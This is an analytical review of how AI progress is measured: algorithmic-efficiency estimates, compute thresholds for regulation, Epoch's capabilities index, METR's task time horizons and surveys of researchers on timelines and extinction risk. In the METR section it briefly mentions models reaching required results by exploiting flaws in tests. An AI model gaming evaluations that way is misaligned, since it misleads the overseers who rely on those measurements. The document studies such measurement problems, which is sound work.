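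Ho now thinks that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name, because much of the gain probably comes from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, and he doubts that design differences could account for that. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about, and they now spend billions of dollars on it. If some of that data mainly prepares models for benchmarks, the measured g will overstate real progress. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, but he admits that this guess could easily change.

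### Gains that depend on scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods. Most individual improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the tested changes gave a gain of 7.9×, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7×. Adding other researchers' estimates for untested improvements brought the total to about 76× for 2012 to 2023. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implied 22,000× for the same period.

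Gundlach and his co-authors then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at increasing scale. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9× to 29× within the experiments. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 models, they estimated a 352× gain from the switch to early Transformers. A change in how developers divided compute between parameters and data contributed another 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

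This annual rate is not far below the older estimate, but the explanation is very different. Developers may have gained most of their efficiency by using more compute with two good ideas, rather than from a steady supply of new ones. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern Transformers appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but shows no progress when compared with a standard Transformer, because its advantage stays at 2×.

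The extrapolation runs about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM experiments, and the total is sensitive to small changes in the fitted slopes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the total from an earlier version of the paper, 6,930×, about twice the current one. The experiments also cover methods only up to 2023, so they leave out reasoning models. Still, they are direct evidence that g can differ between small and large training runs, whereas most of the other estimates are based on the assumption that it doesn't.

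### How long a compute limit stays useful

If the compute needed to reach dangerous capabilities keeps falling, a legal threshold such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP will eventually stop covering them. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, it will fall 100-fold in ln 100 / ln g years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Growth per year (g) | Years for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, as compute grew, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 6.2 |
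| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the capability frontier | 6× | 2.6 |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.1 |

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach. At 40% utilisation, about 96,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that much computation in a month. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed 100-fold, fewer than 1,000 chips could reach the capability in the same time. A regulator relying on the 3× estimate might expect this in 2030, but if the 60× estimate is right, it would happen before the end of 2027.

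Catch-up progress is the better measure here because the regulator needs to know the least compute anyone could use to reach the capability, by any method. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites the whole range from 3× to 60×. It argues that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that limits on compute would become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to reach the capability.

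But historical catch-up rates come from a period when somebody had always built the larger model first, so others could distil it or copy its methods. If a limit stopped everyone from building the first dangerous model, nobody could do this, and the compute needed to build one would probably fall more slowly. A regulator should therefore use the catch-up rate for capabilities that already exist and a lower rate for those the limit has so far prevented. If Gundlach and his co-authors are right, efficiency gains may also be smaller for the small training runs that are hardest to monitor.

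### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, which then produces AI systems that improve it faster. Forethought warns that very dangerous capabilities could emerge suddenly because the loop would need no new hardware. Frontier progress at fixed compute is the relevant measure for this question. Catch-up rates are misleading because distilling a large model into a small one reduces the compute needed to run an existing capability without improving the best model.

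The loop accelerates if the returns to research, r, are greater than 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Some assume that efficiency grows 3× a year, so Ho's preferred figure of 10× would raise them. But if much of the past gain came from growing compute, research contributed less to it and r should be lower.

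*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the second possibility with an extreme case. It considers capability = min(A, T) × T instead of capability = A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until developers get more compute. The appendix also offers another reading of the experiments, in which researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because compute was growing, and might have looked for different methods if compute had been fixed.

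There is little direct evidence on algorithmic progress when compute is fixed. The 76-fold gain that Gundlach and his co-authors found for very small models amounts to about 1.5× a year, but nobody would train a leading model at that scale. A team from the University of Chicago's XLab reported in an Epoch AI guest post, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Ho leans against a software intelligence explosion for this kind of reason, though he doesn't rule it out.

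Forecasts that multiply compute growth by algorithmic progress usually treat the two as independent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies 1.5× for better hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10× a year. Using 6× for algorithms would double the annual rate and raise the total over ten years about a thousandfold. The report also attributes efficiency gains largely to many small changes, whereas experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a few large ones mattered most. If the experiments are right, a slowdown in compute investment would also reduce the factor of 3.

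### Estimates and views of AI risk

The highest estimate comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the organisation most alarmed about AI. The team studies how governments could enforce a pause in AI development, and its research agenda is titled *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Epoch, which has no official view of AI risk, led the work behind the 3× and 6× estimates. Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of models being measured, paid for the work on the 6× estimate, and two of the paper's co-authors were from the company. The lowest estimate comes from an academic group at MIT, funded partly by Open Philanthropy.

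Differences in definition explain this pattern better than differences in view. When Ho and his co-authors directly measured the falling cost of a fixed capability, much as Scher did, their median was 10× a year, with results from 2× to 400×. After weighing the other evidence, Scher's best guess is 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. Neil Thompson of MIT co-authored the 3× estimate, the 2.1× estimate and the study whose data yields anything from 3.5× to 60×.

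It isn't clear which estimate would suit MIRI's views. Fast catch-up strengthens the case for early action, but it also means the compute limits the team studies would stop working sooner.

Each team's judgement shows more clearly in what it chose to emphasise. Ho and his co-authors put their direct estimate in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. Scher made the same method his main analysis, arguing that it was more intuitive and used more data than a slope based on 12 Llama models. Both positions are reasonable. But Scher's title gives the highest of his three figures, so readers who see only the title will come away with a number three times his best guess.

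## Benchmark indices and task-length measurements

The ECI and METR's time horizon both let researchers compare old and new models, which single benchmarks rarely do for more than a year or two. Both measures rose faster after 2024, but how much faster depends on several framing choices.

### How the ECI turns scores into one number

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

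C is a model's capability, which Epoch publishes as the model's ECI. D is a benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is its slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

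Two real benchmarks show how the slope affects scores. In WeirdML, models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, and in ARC-AGI they solve visual puzzles. Epoch estimates the same difficulty for both, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. The table gives the expected scores of two imaginary models.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
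| Model B, ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same 10-point gap in capability produces a difference of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Epoch starts with the scores and infers capabilities from them. Suppose Model A had taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%, while Model B had taken only WeirdML and scored 59%. Their raw scores can't be compared directly, but the formula puts their capabilities at 140 and 150. ARC-AGI also gives more precise estimates for models near its difficulty level, where an error of five percentage points in the score changes the estimated capability by about 1 point, compared with 2.5 points on WeirdML.

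Epoch also has to estimate the difficulties and slopes, using models that have taken several of the same tests. The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks because few models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates how hard these benchmarks are.

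The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two models. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. Because Epoch estimates all the scores together, new results can change the scores of old models. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, fell from 154.0 to 153.1 between two of Epoch's datasets. In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of its statistical model, which it expects to give better estimates of uncertainty. The ECI values below predate the switch.

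### What the benchmarks leave out

The index used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but it also keeps some older ones so that it can place older models on the scale. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists GSM8k (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions), and HellaSwag and WinoGrande (both common-sense reasoning) among the older tests. Many of the older scores come from developers' own reports, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may have published only flattering results. It tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

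The formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out rankings based on head-to-head contests, such as WebDev Arena. The index also omits speed and price, which matter when choosing a model. Ho and his co-authors say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of the work that people pay for. A large improvement in something that no benchmark tests, such as running a project with colleagues who change their minds, wouldn't raise a model's ECI.

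A single score also hides differences between models of similar overall ability. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found a second component that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, posted on LessWrong, rebuilds the index with four separate skills. It argues that some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both people and AI.

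If models have different strengths, the mix of benchmarks affects their ranking. The weighting can change unintentionally because the paper's method treats each benchmark as one unit. If someone split a test into two similar halves, its questions would count roughly twice as much.

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result is consistent with the index, because no point on its scale corresponds to the ability of a competent employee, but it is a good reason not to read a record ECI as evidence that a model can do a particular job.

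### Google DeepMind's part in the method

Google DeepMind, whose models the ECI ranks, funded and helped to write the *Rosetta Stone* paper, the source of the index's method. Epoch discloses this in its overview of the ECI and says the index is an independent product to which it has full rights. Its funding page lists an unnamed "Joint report" with Google DeepMind from 2024/25, which is probably this paper.

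A company that helps design a ranking has an interest in the result. It can do little to influence that result through the formula, which treats all developers alike and uses only benchmark scores, but it can do more through the choice of benchmarks. Judging by the *Rosetta Stone* data, more tests with images would probably help Gemini, and more coding tests would help Claude.

There is no sign that Epoch has chosen benchmarks to suit Google. In its data up to September 2026, no Google model had held the top score since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025. That is weak evidence against bias, because Google's models may have been worse. Epoch also publishes its code, which is a better safeguard because a sceptic can drop any benchmark and see whether the ranking changes. The index's joint origin is a reason to run that check, but does not by itself justify discounting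 the index.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, and estimated from the data when the slope changed. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

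The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fitted better than one in 80–90% of the resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore fairly good, but the exact percentage and month are too uncertain to rely on.

Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. Their finding adds less support than one from separate data would, because they used much the same benchmark results. When they ran their test on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

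Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data can't show which kind of acceleration will continue.

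The fourth measure, based on a newer version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't been training for. The measure also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to use. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check, such as legal advice or management.

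Epoch AI updated the figures with data from 1 September 2026 and found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The ratio suggests that progress became 2.3 times as fast, rather than 1.85 times. The 6-point trend includes non-reasoning models released up to February 2025, by which time reasoning models had overtaken them, so it doesn't describe the overall frontier before the change.

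Claude Fable 5 scored highest in that dataset, at 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, and the intervals overlap so much that the order of the three means little. No model had beaten Fable 5 in the 12 weeks since its release, a gap that could have been mistaken for a slowdown. Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, a score of about 167. The trend line, fitted to records up to June, had projected 165.3 for that date, with a range of 162.0 to 170.8. One successful prediction three months ahead modestly supports the trend, but most forecasts cover a much longer period.

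### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. Epoch uses the same S-shaped curve, but with estimated difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. METR measures each task's length by timing people, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from the scores of AI models.

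In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 14.5 hours. The model may finish much sooner than a person would. It can also fail at shorter tasks, and its 80% horizon was only 1 hour and 3 minutes. A β of about 0.53 fits both values and implies a 66% chance of success on a four-hour task and a 41% chance on a 29-hour one.

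The 50% success threshold is easier to measure, because tasks that a model sometimes completes and sometimes fails give the most information about where the curve lies. The 80% threshold is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, though it still allows one failure in five. For Opus 4.6, the headline figure differs about 14-fold between the two thresholds.

### Too few long tasks

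Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A model that completes most of them has a horizon near or beyond the end of that range, so its estimate depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.8 hours, with an interval of 1.8 to 20.4 hours.

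METR added more tasks in January 2026 and recalculated its estimates for existing models, as *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 137 to 214 minutes. METR notes that the new values generally lie within the old intervals. But the trend is steeper because the older model's estimate fell and the newer model's rose. The doubling time implied by these two models alone fell from about 187 days to about 148.

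In March 2026 METR corrected its calculation, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR publishes new measurements, warns that values above 16 hours are still unreliable with METR's current tasks. It lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". Longer tasks are expensive to add because somebody has to pay a skilled person to do each one, so a single human measurement of a month-long task costs a month's wages.

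In June 2026, METR published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differed because METR scored the model's runs in different ways. If a model gets the required result by exploiting a flaw in the test, for instance, an evaluator can count the run as a success, count it as a failure or discard it.

The lowest of the three values would make GPT-5.6 Sol slightly worse than Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. The highest would mean it could complete half of the tasks that take a person more than six weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of them robust. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 6 points above Opus 4.6, which would imply a horizon of roughly 28 hours. This is only a rough plausibility check, since the relationship may have changed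 and both measures depend heavily on programming tasks.

### Choosing the time window

METR's January 2026 data gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend line starts. The table shows how long the 50% horizon would take, at each rate, to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours (one working month), which is 3.8 doublings. The dates count from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Start of trend line | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached |
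|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | 747 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9× | 497 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17× | 337 days | January 2027 |

The calculation combines a corrected starting point of 12 hours with doubling times from before the March correction. This affects the dates less than the choice of window does. Starting from the uncorrected 14.5 hours would make the dates 24 to 54 days earlier, whereas the dates in the first and last rows are more than a year apart. The correction lowered recent values, so the corrected doubling times are probably slightly longer than those in the table.

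There are reasonable arguments for each window. A trend line starting in 2019 uses the most data, but it includes GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, and averages over very different ways of building models. A line starting in 2024 describes current methods but rests on few models. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, notes that METR's first estimate of the post-2024 trend used only six data points. The post puts recent growth at about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' compute and they can no longer increase it so quickly.

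If that explanation is right, the fastest rate suits a forecast for the next few months better than one for the next five years. Someone planning a long project should at least check whether the plan makes sense in both the first and last rows.

### Objections and METR's replies

Critics of the time horizon often object that METR's tasks are too tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work involves unclear goals, other people and mistakes that are hard to undo. METR's original 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, rated how "messy" each task was. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on the tidier ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is a good reply to the claim that the trend exists only on easy-to-score work. It is less convincing for work such as managing staff, which is much messier than any of METR's tasks.

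Another objection is that the people whose times METR uses are skilled but new to the code they work on. In a small comparison in the same paper, METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a codebase as the people who maintained it. On that basis, a 12-hour horizon could correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for a maintainer. METR presents its horizons as comparisons with people who have little context, so the finding limits how employers can use the figure but doesn't make the measurement wrong.

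METR generally replies to doubts about the level of its estimates by arguing that the trend is so steep that even large errors would have little effect on when AI reaches a given horizon. In 2025, when it put the doubling time at seven months, it argued that a tenfold error would change that date by only about two years. At the rate since 2024, the same error would change it by about ten months. This argument works for errors that affect all models equally, but not for errors that grow as models improve, as they seem to have done with GPT-5.6 Sol.

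METR also warns that it may measure new models late or not at all, so a gap in its chart isn't evidence that progress has stopped. From August to October 2026 it tried a different approach at Anthropic, using internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

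Anthropic's public ECI scores allow a rough check. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, they rose by about 13 points a year. From Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they rose by about 23 points a year, or 1.8 times as fast. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July, the rate falls to 17.5 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier rate. Both ratios are within METR's range, and they differ only because the end date moved by six weeks.

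## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

Benchmarks and task times describe existing AI systems. Evidence about later systems, and about how much harm AI could do, comes largely from asking AI researchers what they expect. AI Impacts has run one such survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), four times. People often quote two results from the 2023 round: a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, and a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. But AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every job, and the 50% date was 69 years later. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

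### How AI Impacts runs the survey

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers. It tried to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, it wanted answers from people with all kinds of views, so the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It also paid respondents around $50 each, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. Of those it contacted, 2,778 people (15%) took part.

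Earlier rounds had covered only NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to the others, which suggests that inviting a wider group did not greatly change the results.

AI Impacts also tests the effect of its own wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. A large difference between the groups' answers must therefore come from the wording. For questions about dates, half the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions ask about the same belief, but for machines that outperform people at every task, the group that gave years put the 50% point 17 years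 away, while the group that gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

Grace and her co-authors combine the two groups by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises over time, and then averaging all the curves. The survey's 50% date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. In 2023 that date was 24 years away, between the quite different answers the two groups gave.

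### Tasks and occupations

The largest known wording effect in the survey involves two descriptions of human-level AI. ESPAI defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both cases, respondents are to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, one would expect respondents to give similar dates for both.

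AI Impacts collected answers for its most recent survey round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the new dates. The table compares the years for which each round's respondents put the chance at 50%.

| Survey round | HLMI (every task) | Full automation (every occupation) | Gap |
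|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The people who answered the question about tasks did none of this, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also think a job involves more than its tasks.

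The gap has become a standard example of framing effects, but people don't always describe it correctly. Sarma and colleagues cite it in their review for RAND and define HLMI as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Under that definition, a later date for full automation would be unsurprising, because automating most professions is easier than automating all of them. The gap is puzzling only because ESPAI's definition of HLMI covers every task.

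AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and showing the range that contains the middle half of respondents. This would stop people from quoting whichever date suits their argument. But the combined date would still be an average of answers to two questions that respondents evidently understood differently.

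Changes over time are more informative than any single date, since a wording effect should be roughly the same each year. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, which is reasonable evidence that AI researchers now expect advanced AI sooner than they did in 2022. How much sooner is harder to say, because the two dates have moved by very different amounts. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date 48 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date hardly moved, while the full automation date moved 28 years later. Grace and her co-authors also repeated questions about 18 specific tasks from the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry, and the newer predictions were later for 15 of them.

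### The chance of extinction

AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 it used three versions of this question, including one that considered only the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the other. It also asked how likely the long-run effects of advanced AI were to be "extremely bad", with extinction as an example, and the median was again 5%. According to AI Impacts, at least 95% of respondents answered each of the two types of question. Some critics had thought that only a small part of the sample did, because each version went to only some of the respondents.

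Changing the wording affected these answers much less than it affected the dates, at least for the wordings AI Impacts tried. Many headlines shortened the result to a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but the question also covered futures in which people survive and permanently lose control of what happens to them. A respondent who thought extinction almost impossible could still have answered 5%.

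In 2024 the median answer to the general version of the question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more choose 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the question. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 51% did so across all three versions, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers probably became more worried, but by much less than the medians suggest.

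The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. They probably also underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

### The London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects to asking researchers for predictions. It argues that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The UCL team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words.

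Of the 4,260 people in the final dataset, 3,718 answered the question. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%.

The ranking depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she did most of the sorting and that it involved subjective judgement. "Alignment and control" (4.0% of answers) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately from existential risk, although ESPAI's question puts disempowerment and extinction together. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, combining all three would give 8.4%, enough for fourth place. But one could also combine the categories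 for different kinds of bad use, and Karanam reports that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of those. However one groups the answers, only a small minority of researchers worry most about extinction or losing control of AI.

A researcher can give the typical answer to both surveys without contradicting herself. Suppose she thinks that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction or something similar, and is certain that it will spread misinformation. She would enter 10% in AI Impacts' survey. In the London survey she could reasonably write "misinformation", because it is already happening and she expects more of it every year. Portfolio likewise notes that someone can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems from day to day.

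ESPAI's data suggests that many researchers do think this way. In 2024, 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly chosen goals, even though half the sample gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The London team found that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, which can be reconciled with a median of 5% for extinction. ESPAI found similar optimism in 2023, when 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

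A third group of experts gave both kinds of answer in a single study. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which panel members rate risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their ratings. All but three of the 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. These probabilities aren't comparable with ESPAI's, because a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The panel didn't agree on which risk comes first. When members named their top three concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

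The two surveys of researchers therefore support different claims about AI priorities. ESPAI is good evidence against the idea that AI researchers consider extinction too unlikely to think about, and it provides a rough probability for anyone who wants to compare risks by multiplying the chance of each harm by its size. The London survey is good evidence against the idea that most AI researchers consider extinction the main problem, but it doesn't show that they think extinction is unlikely, because they weren't asked to estimate its probability.

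O'Donovan and his co-authors go further and argue that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology, and that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. A list of people's greatest worries can't settle whether that is right, because the answer depends on how much weight to give an unlikely but enormous harm. A funder would also need to know how much its money could reduce each risk, which neither team tried to measure.

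AI Impacts did ask about one priority directly. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety. They agreed far less about the speed of AI development. Asked which global pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Many researchers evidently believe that AI could be catastrophic but still don't want to slow it down.

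### Who answered, and how many

AI Impacts argues that its methods are stronger than the London team's, partly because of its higher response rate. It puts its 2023 rate at 15% and the London team's at 4%. The London team, O'Donovan and his co-authors, gives its rate as 7.6%. Both London figures are correct, but they measure different things.

| London survey | People | Share of 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
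| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The UCL team gives the 7.6% figure right after the number of completed surveys, so a reader could easily mistake it for the completion rate. The team then excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys, keeping only those from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so its response rate is about the same whether one counts people who started or people who finished. The fairest comparison is probably between ESPAI's 15% and the UCL survey's 5.3%.

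For the 2024 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them, after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. The 2024 round was smaller than both the 2023 round and the London survey, which had closed five months earlier. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* nevertheless calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which was true only of the 2023 round.

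The difference in response rates isn't surprising. The London team paid nothing and sent only two reminders. It also invited a broader group, researchers with AI papers in a large online archive, including social scientists who study AI and researchers in other sciences who use it. A higher response rate is better, other things being equal, but at least 85% of the people invited to each survey didn't take part. Neither rate is high enough to rule out bias, because the people who answered may differ from those who didn't.

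Self-selection can badly distort survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the organisers asked the audience almost the same extinction question as AI Impacts. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey, ESPAI. The Harvard team changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later, but much of the difference probably arose because people who attend a talk on existential risk are already worried about it.

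Interviews have the same problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series in which the nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety team members are overrepresented. Such interviews show what some well-informed people think, but they are not a representative poll.

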